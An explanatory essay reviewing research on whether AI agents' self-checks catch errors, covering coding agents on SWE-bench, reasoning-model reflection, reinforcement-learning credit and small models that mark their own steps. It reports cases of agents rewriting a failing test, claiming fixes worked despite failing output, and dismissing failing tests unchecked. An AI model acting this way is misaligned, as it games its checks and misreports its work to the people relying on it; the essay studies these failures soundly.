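# Do the self-checks that AI agents learn under outcome-based selection catch errors?

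## What separates a real check from a ritual?

AI systems that write software or solve mathematical problems often review their own work. They reread their reasoning, write and run tests, and then report that they have verified the result. Here, a check is a step whose stated purpose is to find errors in work already done, whether or not it finds any.

An agent's fix can pass the agent's own test and still be wrong, as happened with a bug in Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, so that {"foo": "bar"} appeared with single quotation marks. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) gave the bug report to an automated repair system, which wrote a fix and a test based on the example in the report. The fix failed the test. The system then rewrote the fix to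 use Python's standard JSON converter and to show an empty placeholder whenever the conversion raised an error. The new fix passed, so the system counted the job as a success and stopped, but the fix was still wrong. Django's own test for this bug, which was hidden from the system, includes a value that JSON cannot represent and requires the page to display it anyway, while the new code shows only the placeholder. In the same experiment, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 first-draft fixes that passed the tests the system had generated for them were wrong.

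AI agents run on language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write prose, proofs and code. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it often re-examines earlier steps along the way. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task.

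Developers often improve AI agents by outcome-based selection, which means training or choosing them by whether the final result is right, without scoring the steps that led to it. Benchmarks also tend to score only the result. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, counts a fix as correct if it passes tests that the agent cannot see. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (Zhang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) points out that a messy attempt that ends in a correct fix gets the same score as a clean one. A check that catches errors and a step that only resembles one also get the same score whenever the final fix is the same, so training could produce either.

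### From flag to repair to better result

A check is real if it flags wrong work more often than right work, the flag leads to a repair, and the repair improves the result. A ritual looks like a check but fails at least one of these conditions. An agent can perform a ritual without trying to deceive anyone, much like a human reviewer who signs off on every document.

Two numbers describe how well a check detects errors. The hit rate is the share of wrong results that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right results that it flags as wrong. Both are needed, because a check that flags everything has a perfect hit rate. A check that flags 30% of wrong results and 30% of right ones gives no information about which results are wrong, even if it looks thorough. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses equivalent measures for tests that coding agents write. Its wrong-patch detection rate is the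 hit rate, and its correct-patch acceptance rate is one minus the false-alarm rate (a patch is a proposed change to the code).

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a case in which one model's correct fix and another's incorrect fix passed the same test. The bug was in a Django object that passes a command's output along. Calling its flush function, which should push any waiting text out at once, had no effect. The test writes some text, calls flush, writes again, and then asserts that a flush has reached the underlying output at some point. Qwen3-Coder-30B put a flush inside the write function and left the flush function broken. Its fix passed because the writes before and after the broken call triggered the flush that the test checks for. It also crashed on some outputs that had worked before. The test came from the Django project, not the agent, so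 human-written checks can also fail to distinguish correct fixes from incorrect ones.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on building 73 software features in successive stages, with no feedback from the hidden tests. The new code was right in 52.7% of stages where the agent's last test run passed and 45.2% of those where it failed. The paper's counts imply a hit rate of about 15% and a false-alarm rate of about 13%, if stages without a clear test result count as unflagged. The last run's result therefore barely distinguished wrong code from right code. However, a stage counts as a pass if an earlier test failed and the agent then made a sound repair, so testing along the way may have helped more than these rates suggest.

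The same agents seldom acted on a failing test. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with one, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or already broken, but it had checked this by running the test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321. Some of the dismissals must have been correct, since the code was often right despite the failing test. But an agent that dismisses nearly every failing test without checking gets no benefit from the tests that reveal real errors. For errors left over from a previous stage, the weak point was detection, since the agents missed them about 95% of the time but repaired 34 of the 50 they noticed.

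*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) gives examples of such breaks, drawn from 150 failed attempts by systems built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some agents tested a plotting bug by confirming that the program produced an image, without examining the image. Others ran a valid test, got output that plainly showed a failure, and concluded that the fix had worked. In one Django task, the agent rewrote a failing test, arguing that the new version would "better match real Django usage".

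Even when a flag leads to a change, the result may be no better. In the JSON fix, the generated test correctly rejected the first draft, but the second draft was also wrong. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the procedure on the 220 Claude drafts that had failed their generated tests. The system revised 22 of them until the tests passed, but 14 of those 22 failed the hidden tests. Of the eight that were correct, one had been correct before revision. Two other correct drafts became wrong during revision, so the net gain was five rather than the apparent eight.

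A check can be real even if it changes nothing. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed recorded runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B and found that after its first passing test it ran 18 more commands on average, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In the simpler of two agent set-ups, this extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of them the model then submitted the patch it already had. Most of the later checks were confirmatory, meaning that they left the earlier result unchanged, whereas a corrective check replaces a wrong result with a right one. A confirmatory test may still be a real check if it would have failed on a wrong patch, but the record of one successful run cannot show whether it would have.

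### Steps that help for another reason

Asking a model to review its answers can also raise accuracy without catching errors. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) show in *The Calibration Floor* that scores may rise because the review gives the model another chance to state its answer in a form the grading program can read. These programs extract the final answer from free text and mark it wrong if they cannot find it, for instance because the model ran out of space before stating it. Chen, Qu and Wang separated the questions where the program could read both the original and the reviewed answer from those where it could read only one. In five comparisons with two very large models, accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 percentage points after review, while the net change among questions with two readable answers was zero. The samples were small, but the pattern also held in their larger experiments on smaller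 models, where formatting effects outweighed changes of answer.

Self-checks can also improve results in ways other than catching errors. A second look adds computation, and it may be a fresh attempt that succeeds by luck where the first one failed. Training examples that contain re-examination may teach a model to reason better in general, even if the re-examination never exposes an error. Agents can also use test files to observe what a program does. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found that test files written by five models contained more statements that print values than assertions that check them.

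These benefits are worth having, but they don't justify trusting a result just because the model has reviewed it. If a review helps only by giving the model a second try, it gives no new reason to doubt a wrong answer that survives, and the user learns nothing about that particular answer from the statement "I have checked this."

### When revision gains more than it loses

Many checks revise the work in place: the model looks at its draft and either keeps it or replaces it. Whether this pays depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the chance that a wrong draft becomes right, and b the chance that a right draft becomes wrong. Before the check, accuracy is 1 − p. Afterwards it is (1 − p)(1 − b) + p·c, since the correct results are the right drafts that survived plus the wrong drafts that the check rescued. Subtracting one from the other gives

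change in accuracy = p·c − (1 − p)·b

Suppose a check corrects 30% of wrong drafts (c = 0.30) and spoils 5% of right ones (b = 0.05). If the share of wrong drafts, p, is 0.20, then out of 1,000 drafts the check corrects 60 and spoils 40, which raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. For a better model with p = 0.10, a check with the same c and b corrects 30 and spoils 45, which lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, because there are fewer wrong drafts to correct and more right ones to spoil. The check raises accuracy only when p is above b/(b + c), which here is one draft in seven.

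Chen, Qu and Wang write the gain from revision in terms of four rates, in which c is the hit rate times the chance that a flagged wrong draft becomes right, and b is the false-alarm rate times the chance that a flagged right draft becomes wrong. A hit rate of 60%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a 50% chance of each change would produce the numbers above. When those two chances are equal, revision raises accuracy only if the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate exceeds the ratio of right drafts to wrong ones. Here the first ratio is 6, so revision raises accuracy at p = 0.20, where there are four right drafts for every wrong one, but lowers it at p = 0.10, where there are nine. A check that flags wrong work six times as often as right work can therefore still lower accuracy, and for a given hit rate, the better the first drafts are, the lower the false-alarm rate must be for revision to help.

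Repeating the check does not get around this. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) split accuracy after self-correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) follows the split over many rounds. If c and b stay the same from round to round, the chance of a right answer converges to c/(b + c) wherever it started. For the check in the example, that limit is 85.7%, so repeated checking raises the accuracy of a model that starts at 80% but lowers it for one that starts at 90%. The derivation concerns a single question and assumes that the model sees only its latest answer, so applying it to a whole set of tasks is a simplification.

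Real values of b can be much lower than 5%. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a second pass reviewed the first patch for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading the code, without running tests. Two of the 407 correct patches became wrong (b ≈ 0.5%) and eight of the 93 wrong ones became correct (c ≈ 9%), a net gain of six tasks, or 1.2 percentage points. The formula gives the size of the gain but not its cause, because c includes patches fixed by a lucky second attempt as well as those fixed by spotting the mistake.

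### Why success rates mislead

Task difficulty affects both whether an agent checks its work and whether it succeeds, so a higher success rate among agents that check would not by itself show that the checks catch errors.

Suppose an agent solves 90% of 100 easy tasks and 30% of 100 hard ones. It also has a checking step that does nothing, which it runs on 80 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones, perhaps because on hard tasks it tends to run out of time before it can check.

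| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the inert check | 72 of 80 solved | 6 of 20 solved | 78% solved |
| Without it | 18 of 20 solved | 24 of 80 solved | 42% solved |

Checked tasks succeed 36 points more often than unchecked ones, but only because the agent checks easy tasks more often than hard ones. With or without the check, 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard tasks succeed. Such a large difference between easy and hard tasks is realistic. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025), agents running on older models solved 66–73% of the easy SWE-bench Verified tasks and 4.8–19% of the hard ones.

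Difficulty can also make a useless check look harmful. If the agent ran its inert check on 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones, the totals would swap. Real records show something similar. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) reports that agents include more tests as human-rated difficulty rises. Across the six models that Chen, Peng and colleagues studied, agents that had written test files ran them an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed and 4.82 times on tasks they solved. An agent that is stuck has more occasion to rerun its tests, so this difference doesn't show that running tests causes failure. Chen, Peng and colleagues state that these comparisons do not estimate a causal effect.

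Comparing attempts at the same task removes this problem but can introduce another. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined the length of attempts by 19 agents. Earlier work had found that failed attempts were longer, but it had pooled easy and hard tasks. Comparing different agents on tasks that only some of them solved gave the opposite result to comparing each agent's own attempts across tasks, because the agents differed in ability just as the tasks differed in difficulty. Stronger agents may simply work longer or test more. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares only repeated attempts by the same model at the same task.

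Across all stages in *FeatureArc*, code that passed the agent's last test was right 7.5 percentage points more often than code that failed it. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the difference shrank to 5 percentage points, and some of that may still reflect differences in the agents' programming ability.

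## Why would selection on outcomes produce checks that catch nothing?

Someone comparing success rates can mistake an inert check for a useful one. Outcome-based training can also spread inert checks, but the fact that it rewards successful attempts, many of which contain checks, is not enough to explain why.

### How much credit an inert step earns

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For problems with a known answer, the score can simply be +1 for right and −1 for wrong. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same score. So "Let me double-check" gets +1 in a right answer even if the check that follows is empty, and a check that finds a real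 mistake gets −1 if the answer later goes wrong for another reason.

Suppose that at one point in one problem a model writes a check in 70% of its attempts, and that it succeeds 60% of the time whether or not it checks. Each success scores +1 and each failure scores −1. In 1,000 attempts, those with the check have 420 successes and 280 failures, for a total score of +140, and those without it have 180 successes and 120 failures, for a total of +60. Both totals are positive, but making one option more likely makes the other less likely. In the standard method, each point scored with the check raises the tendency to check by 0.3 units, and each point scored without it lowers that tendency by 0.7 units, because the rarer choice gets the larger adjustment. The net change in the tendency to check is 140 × 0.3 − 60 × 0.7 = 0.

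In general, if π is the chance that the model checks at this point,

expected push toward checking ∝ π(1 − π) × (success rate with the check − success rate without it)

An inert check doesn't change the success rate, so on average it gets no net credit, however many successes it appears in. Selection makes useful checks more common and harmful ones less common.

An inert check has zero effect on training only on average, however, and training works with small samples. Zhu, Xia and colleagues drew eight attempts at each problem. If four of the eight contain an inert check and each attempt has an even chance of success, the checked and unchecked attempts succeed equally often only 27% of the time. In the other 73%, luck pushes the model toward checking or away from it. Most of these pushes cancel over time, but if a run of luck makes either option very rare, training has little chance to bring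 it back because the model hardly ever tries it. Noise can also hide a small benefit. If a check raises the success rate from 60% to 65%, the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 750 attempts with the check and 750 without.

The zero also applies to a single point in a single problem, whereas a model uses the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) for every point in every problem. If rechecking a long multiplication catches errors, training makes rechecking more likely there, and the habit can carry over to one-line sums, where it catches nothing and earns no credit of its own.

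Inert checks can also spread through imitation. Developers often train a new model to copy only the successful attempts of an earlier one. The agent in the earlier example ran its inert check on 80 of 100 easy tasks and 20 of 100 hard ones. The check appears in half of all attempts but in 78 of the 120 successes, or 65%, because most successes come from easy tasks. A new model will learn to check 65% of the time if it cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones, and will copy the original pattern if it can. If the first agent had checked mainly on hard tasks, the check would appear in only 35% of the successes, so keeping only the successes would have made it rarer.

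Once an inert check has become common, training on a right-or-wrong score does not select against it, because the extra tokens don't affect the score. A length penalty would change this, as would a token limit tight enough that some attempts run out of room. Either would make the check slightly lower the score, so training would select against it.

### Selection of a step and selection for it

Biologists have a similar problem with traits that spread because they come along with useful ones. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with one of his son's toys, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs with holes. The holes get smaller from top to bottom, so when the child shakes the cylinder, the smallest balls end up at the bottom. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, the toy also collects green balls there. This is selection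 *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones, because their size got them through the holes. Evolving Thoughts' *Does teleology hang on in Venice* quotes Sober's slogan that "selection of" does not imply "selection for".

Training can likewise involve selection *of* checking without selection *for* catching errors. The written check may occur alongside something else that improves the outcome, such as a longer answer or a fresh attempt at the problem. Counting how often checks appear in a trained model shows only what there was selection of. Finding out what there was selection for requires separating the properties, as dropping a small red ball into the toy would separate size from color. For checks, this means comparing a model that checks with one that writes just as much text without checking.

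The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that facts of this kind depend on "a very local law" that covers one particular sorting device. His point applies to AI training, where a right-or-wrong score with unlimited tokens and the same score with a tight token limit are different devices. They may select for different things even with the same model and problems.

### The pigeons and the clock

B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) describes an experiment in which a clock gave hungry pigeons in a cage food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight birds still developed a distinct routine. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

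Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. The bird happens to be doing something when the food appears, so it tends to do it again and is more likely to be doing it the next time food appears. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. Skinner compared the result to rituals for changing one's luck at cards. The behavior could be very persistent. After he turned off the clock, one bird made more than 10,000 of its side-to-side hops before it nearly stopped.

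If this account is right, it is close to the tempting argument that checks get stronger because they coincide with reward. Training that uses only successes can behave somewhat like this. When Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained a mathematics model only on its own right answers, it became more accurate on a single attempt, but its answers became less varied. Given more than eight attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the original model did. They concluded that this kind of training strengthens whatever behavior already dominates.

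Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) cast doubt on Skinner's explanation in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. They repeated the study and recorded what each bird did in every second between meals. Four pigeons received food on a timer, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Their behavior settled into two kinds. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning in quarter circles or flapping their wings, and these acts rarely coincided with food. As the next meal approached, they switched to the second kind and continued until the food came. In all four birds, this eventually became pecking, usually at the wall with the food opening.

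In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, and they were most often doing this when food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should therefore have made it their dominant behavior, but pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked in the earlier ones. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that the animal's own repertoire supplies behavior suited to the situation (pigeons peck at food, so they come to peck when they expect it), and that reinforcement then works mainly by eliminating some of that behavior.

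One bird that fits less neatly kept its head in the opening as its final act until the experimenters changed its schedule. Skinner also stood by his observation, writing in *Upon Further Reflection* that he had repeated it many times and that the form of the routine was unpredictable. The two sides therefore disagree about where the form comes from, and the same question applies to a language model's checks.

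### Checking habits that exist before the training

Part of the answer for language models is that they can have a repertoire of checking behaviors before selection on outcomes begins. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model without special reasoning training, with a version that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On 500 mathematics problems, the original model reflected, meaning that it re-examined what it had already derived in its written reasoning, in about 0.6% of its answers. The imitator did so in almost all of them.

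They then gave the original model the imitator's reasoning up to the point where the imitator had written "wait", and let the original model continue. It now reflected in 18.6% of cases. The habit was therefore already present, though rare, and the later training made it much more common. The imitator never went through reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows the effect of copying a model that did. The comparison also counts signs of reflection whether or not it exposed an error.

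Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether such habits affect what a model can gain from reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores and received the same training, after which Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

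Qwen's answers already contained more verification (checking intermediate results) and more backtracking (giving up a failing approach and trying another). To find out whether these habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of worked examples that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen. Examples with no reasoning left it at roughly 30–35%, and so did examples that matched the worked ones in length but contained only placeholder tokens. Like the small red ball in Sober's toy, the placeholder examples separated two properties that usually occur together, and they showed that extra length did not help without the habits.

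Llama did just as well when every example ended in a wrong solution, as long as the examples contained the right habits. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits matter more than the correctness of the examples. Training Llama on mathematical web text rich in these habits also produced the improvement.

A wrong final solution in Countdown may still contain sound checks, since an attempt can correctly reject five bad combinations and never find a good one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that empty checks are enough. It had no examples in which the checks approved wrong sums, which would have tested whether the form alone suffices. Checking is also unusually easy in Countdown, because the model only has to compare a result with the target. Qwen's check "8*35 is 280 which is too high", for example, does catch a bad combination. Later in training, Qwen wrote fewer such comments and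 tried one combination after another until it reached the target, so visible checking can decline while the search continues.

When the examples taught Llama all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backward from the target. When the examples paired backtracking with only one of the weakened habits, that habit persisted. It may have been useful when it had fewer habits to compete with, or it may have persisted because it came along with backtracking.

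### A real check that training made more lenient

Training's effect on checks is hard to follow in large models because the checks are free text and nobody knows which steps were wrong. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, avoided both problems by building small models, with 1, 4 or 16 million parameters, that multiply whole numbers or solve Sudoku puzzles. The models use no natural language. They propose one step at a time, such as multiplying by one digit or filling in some cells, and then mark it as right or wrong. If a model marks a step as wrong, it discards that step and draws another from the same position.

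The models started with a real check, because Yu and colleagues first trained them to predict whether an expert program would label each of their steps right or wrong. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a score of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since the expert program could also judge every label the models predicted later, the researchers could measure how outcome-based training changed the check.

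Learning to check its steps can help a model even when running the check lowers its score. The 1-million-parameter model solved 2.0% of hard multiplications before it learned to mark its steps and 52.7% afterwards, with the marking switched off in both tests. Switching it on lowered the score to 44.6%. Extra practice alone does not explain the gain, because a version that had the same additional worked examples but learned to give a separate mark for each part of a step reached only 2.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that predicting whether a step is right improves the model's internal representation of the problem.

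#### When redrawing raises accuracy

Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right. Let e+ be the chance that the check accepts a wrong step, and e− the chance that it rejects a right one. (One sentence in the paper's discussion of reinforcement learning swaps the two symbols.) The hit rate is then 1 − e+ and the false-alarm rate is e−. In a simplified problem that needs n right steps in a row, and where one accepted wrong step ruins the answer, only accepted steps matter:

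share of accepted steps that are right = μ(1 − e−) / [μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+]

Accuracy is this share raised to the power n, compared with μⁿ without a check. Yu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited redraws, the check does at least as well as no check exactly when e− + e+ ≤ 1, which means that the hit rate is at least as high as the false-alarm rate. If the hit rate is higher, accuracy rises even if the check is weak.

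Redraws take time, and the average number of steps needed to reach a right answer is

n / [μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+]

The denominator is the chance that the check accepts a step, so rejecting more right steps makes the attempt longer and accepting more wrong steps makes it shorter.

The table uses an example problem with 10 steps, each right with probability 0.8. It compares no check, a weak check, and the same weak check after it has drifted toward accepting nearly everything. In the last two columns, an attempt fails if it has not finished within the stated number of draws.

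| | Accuracy, unlimited draws | Average draws | Accuracy, at most 11 draws | Accuracy, at most 12 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10.7% | 10 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Weak check (e− = 0.1, e+ = 0.7) | 16.9% | 11.6 | 9.0% | 13.0% |
| After the drift (e− = 0.02, e+ = 0.95) | 11.4% | 10.3 | 11.1% | 11.4% |

With unlimited draws, the drift removes most of the benefit. With a limit of 11, which leaves room for a single redraw, the drifted check does better than the original, which too often uses up the redraw on a step that was already right. With a limit of 12, the original does better again, so whether a score based only on the final answer favors the drift would depend on the limit.

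#### Why a weak check can still work here

The weak check in the table flags 30% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones. Suppose the model revises each flagged step in place, and each revision has a 50% chance of changing a wrong step to right or a right step to wrong. Accuracy on a single step would then fall from 80% to 79%. If the model instead replaced each flagged step with one new sample, accuracy would rise to 83.2%.

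The difference is that a fresh draw is right 80% of the time whatever it replaces. If the check wrongly rejects a right step, the replacement will probably be right too. With p for the share of wrong first draws, a single redraw changes accuracy by

p(1 − p) × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

This is positive whenever the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate, no matter how good the model already is, but the same isn't guaranteed for revision in place.

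The advantage depends on redraws being as good as first draws. A model that has just failed at a step may be likely to fail at it again, and Yu and colleagues show that the condition for a guaranteed improvement is then stricter. In the example, the check does harm unless the redraw is right more than 57% of the time. This may explain why the check hurt the smallest multiplication model, which rejected 37.6% of its right steps on hard problems. Its first draw was always its most probable step, but its redraws were random samples, so it often replaced a good step with a less reliable one.

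Sometimes the error is in an earlier step, so redrawing the current one can't fix it. Yu and colleagues therefore also let the models go back to an earlier step after several rejections. On hard Sudoku puzzles, one 4-million-parameter model solved 5.2% without checks, 16.9% with redraws and 45.7% when it could also go back. In multiplication, going back gave no advantage over redrawing. A wrong running total is harder to spot than a wrong Sudoku board, which often breaks a visible rule, because the model has to recalculate the total to find the error.

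#### What the right-or-wrong score did to the check

After reinforcement learning, the 4-million-parameter multiplication model rejected 1.8% of right steps on hard problems, down from 23.6%, but it accepted 55.5% of wrong steps, up from 2.4%. Yu and colleagues found that the acceptance of wrong steps rose in 20 of the 25 cases where the rejection of right steps fell by more than 5 percentage points. Training had mostly made the models more likely to accept any step, right or wrong, which is much easier to learn than telling the two apart.

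The final scores nevertheless improved. With the check on, the multiplication model's accuracy on hard problems rose from 62.2% to 77.0%. With the check off, it rose from 56.9% to 73.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from proposing better steps, and the check's contribution shrank from 5.3 points to 3.4. A lenient check also does less harm when the proposed steps are better, because there are fewer wrong ones to let through. Someone who saw only the rising score and the marks after every step could easily have concluded that the model was getting better at checking.

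The drift did not always make the check less useful. In the 4-million-parameter Sudoku model that gave one mark per step, the share of wrong steps accepted on hard puzzles rose from 41.3% to 70.0%, yet the check's contribution grew from 5.4 points to 9.9. The simple formula does not predict this result, which suggests that a falling hit rate alone does not prove a check has stopped being useful.

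Yu and colleagues attribute the drift to the limited number of steps available during training, as in the 11-draw column. Running out did less harm in their program than in that column, because an attempt that used up its checked steps continued without checks instead of failing. Poor redraws may therefore also be part of the cause, since they make rejecting a right step harmful even when there is time to spare.

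Yu and colleagues also isolated the effect of false alarms. They let a multiplication model choose whether to check each step, and replaced its own marks with the expert program's marks, to which they added a controlled amount of error. The check accepted 10% of wrong steps in both versions. During training, the model came to check 59.8% of its steps when 10% of right steps were rejected, but stopped checking altogether when 40% were.

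The abandoned check still caught 90% of errors and easily met the condition e− + e+ ≤ 1. In the 10-step example it would raise accuracy from 10.7% to 66%, given unlimited draws, but an attempt would take 20 draws on average instead of 10. A model can avoid the extra draws by skipping the check, unless it has to write a mark after every step. In that case it can avoid them only by approving nearly everything, and the check remains in the record after it has stopped catching errors.

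## How often does a reasoning model's second look correct an error?

Before reasoning models, users generally had to ask a model to check its work, and doing so often made the answers worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to solve grade-school word problems, review its solutions and answer again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier papers had reported gains because they used the known answers to decide when to stop, so a model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. When GPT-4 was tested this way, its accuracy rose to 97.5%. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found that self-correction worked where reliable outside feedback was available, such as the output of running code, or where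 large-scale training had taught a model to do it. Simply asking a model to review its answer also worked on a few tasks that suit review unusually well, such as those whose answers consist of parts the model can check one by one.

Reasoning models re-examine their work without being asked, and many have had large-scale outcome-based training, which could in principle teach them to correct errors. They often state an answer partway through their reasoning and then continue, so we can compare the first stated answer with the last to see what the reasoning in between changed.

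### Most reflection confirms the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for eight reasoning models released that year, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model produced 3,427 outputs on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that stated an answer to the problem, and Kang and colleagues counted the text between one stated answer and the next as one reflection. In a sample of 100 outputs, human readers accepted 94% of the marked answers.

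More than 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and usually less than 2% corrected one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also wrote the most of it on the easiest problems, where it seemed least necessary. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 answers per output on MATH500, the easiest set, and 4.3 on AIME 2024, from a demanding US school competition.

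*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also covers checks of intermediate results. GPT-5 sorted the reflective steps of four models into "rethinks", which change the strategy, and "rechecks", which verify something already derived. About 85–95% of the rechecks found no error. But the share depends on which rechecks are counted. In a pool of 10,000 rechecks collected from older competition problems, GPT-5 judged that about 30% had found or corrected an error.

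### A perfect check would mostly confirm too

A check that never missed an error would produce similar percentages, so these don't show that the checks are ritual. If 80 of 100 first answers are right, a perfect check confirms 80 and corrects 20. Repetition lowers the corrective share further. If the model reflects four times on every problem, the first reflection corrects each wrong answer and the other three confirm the new one, so only 20 of the 400 reflections, or 5%, are corrective.

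Real outputs resemble this example. The tables in *First Try Matters* imply that Qwen3-8B got about 21% of its first answers wrong and then gave an average of four more answers per output. Even if the second answer had corrected every wrong first answer, about 95% of the later answers would only have confirmed the one before. A confirmatory share above 90% therefore can't show whether the checks are excellent, useless or somewhere in between. The same is true of rechecks of intermediate results if most of those results are already right.

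The confirmatory share also adds together two opposite outcomes, since confirming a right answer is a success and confirming a wrong one is a miss. It is more informative to ask how many of the wrong first answers end up right. Kang and colleagues do not report this figure, but their tables allow an estimate:

net share corrected = (final accuracy − first-answer accuracy) / (100% − first-answer accuracy)

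This figure is net of any right answers that reflection turns wrong, so the true share of wrong answers corrected may be higher. It ranges from 7% to 19% across the eight models. Qwen3-8B is at the top of the range, with accuracy that rose from 81.2% to 84.7%. Its gain of 3.5 points looks small partly because it had only 18.8 points left to gain, but more than four-fifths of the errors still remained.

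The results differ greatly between problem sets, which the averages don't show. The table gives the eight models' mean on each set, calculated from the same source.

| Problem set | Wrong first answers | Net gain from reflection | Net share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 9.1% | 3.8 points | 42% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.9% | 6.0 points | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 2.1 points | 5% |
| AMC | 11.6% | 0.6 points | 5% |
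| AIME 2024 | 26.8% | 0.6 points | 2% |

The second look is a useful check on MATH500 but corrects almost no errors on AIME 2024. Errors on easy problems may more often be slips that a model can detect, while errors on hard ones may come from a mistaken idea that the model uses again when it rechecks its work.

Errors in extracting answers may explain part of the difference. AIME answers are always whole numbers, but MATH500 and OlympiadBench also ask for expressions, which are harder to extract from running text. If the extractor misreads a correct first answer and later reads the same answer properly, this counts as a correction even though the model never made one. Human readers rejected 6% of the extracted answers, and only 9% of first answers on MATH500 count as wrong, so a few misreadings could inflate the 42% considerably.

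### What models lose when checking stops early

Kang and colleagues also estimated the value of reflection by cutting it off. A small detector followed Qwen3-8B's reasoning and ended it at the first stated answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so wrong answers rose by a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.1%. In another version, a second small model predicted from the problem alone whether reflection was likely to correct an error, and if so, the reasoning could continue to the third answer. This reduced the accuracy loss from 3.8 points to 2.9 and the token saving to 24.5%.

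Stopping early lowered scores by an average of 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had appeared to add, but the two figures differ more on individual test sets. On MATH500, stopping early lowered the score by 3.0 points, while the scores of the first and final answers had differed by 5.2. On AIME 2024, it lowered the score by 4.2 points, while the first and final scores had differed by only 0.4. The detector judged one sentence at a time, so it may have stopped some AIME attempts at an intermediate result.

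For Qwen3-8B, comparing answers suggests that reflection corrected 67% of the errors on MATH500 and 2% on AIME 2024. Cutting the reflection off suggests 54% and 19%. Both methods show reflection working better on the easier MATH500 problems, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Long and colleagues intervened more lightly. Whenever a model began a recheck, their program inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. Doing this at every recheck shortened the reasoning of three models by 11–13% and lowered their average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The rechecks had therefore prevented some errors, even though most of them only confirmed the existing result. The inserted sentence did not always stop the model from checking, so removing the rechecks completely might have lowered accuracy further.

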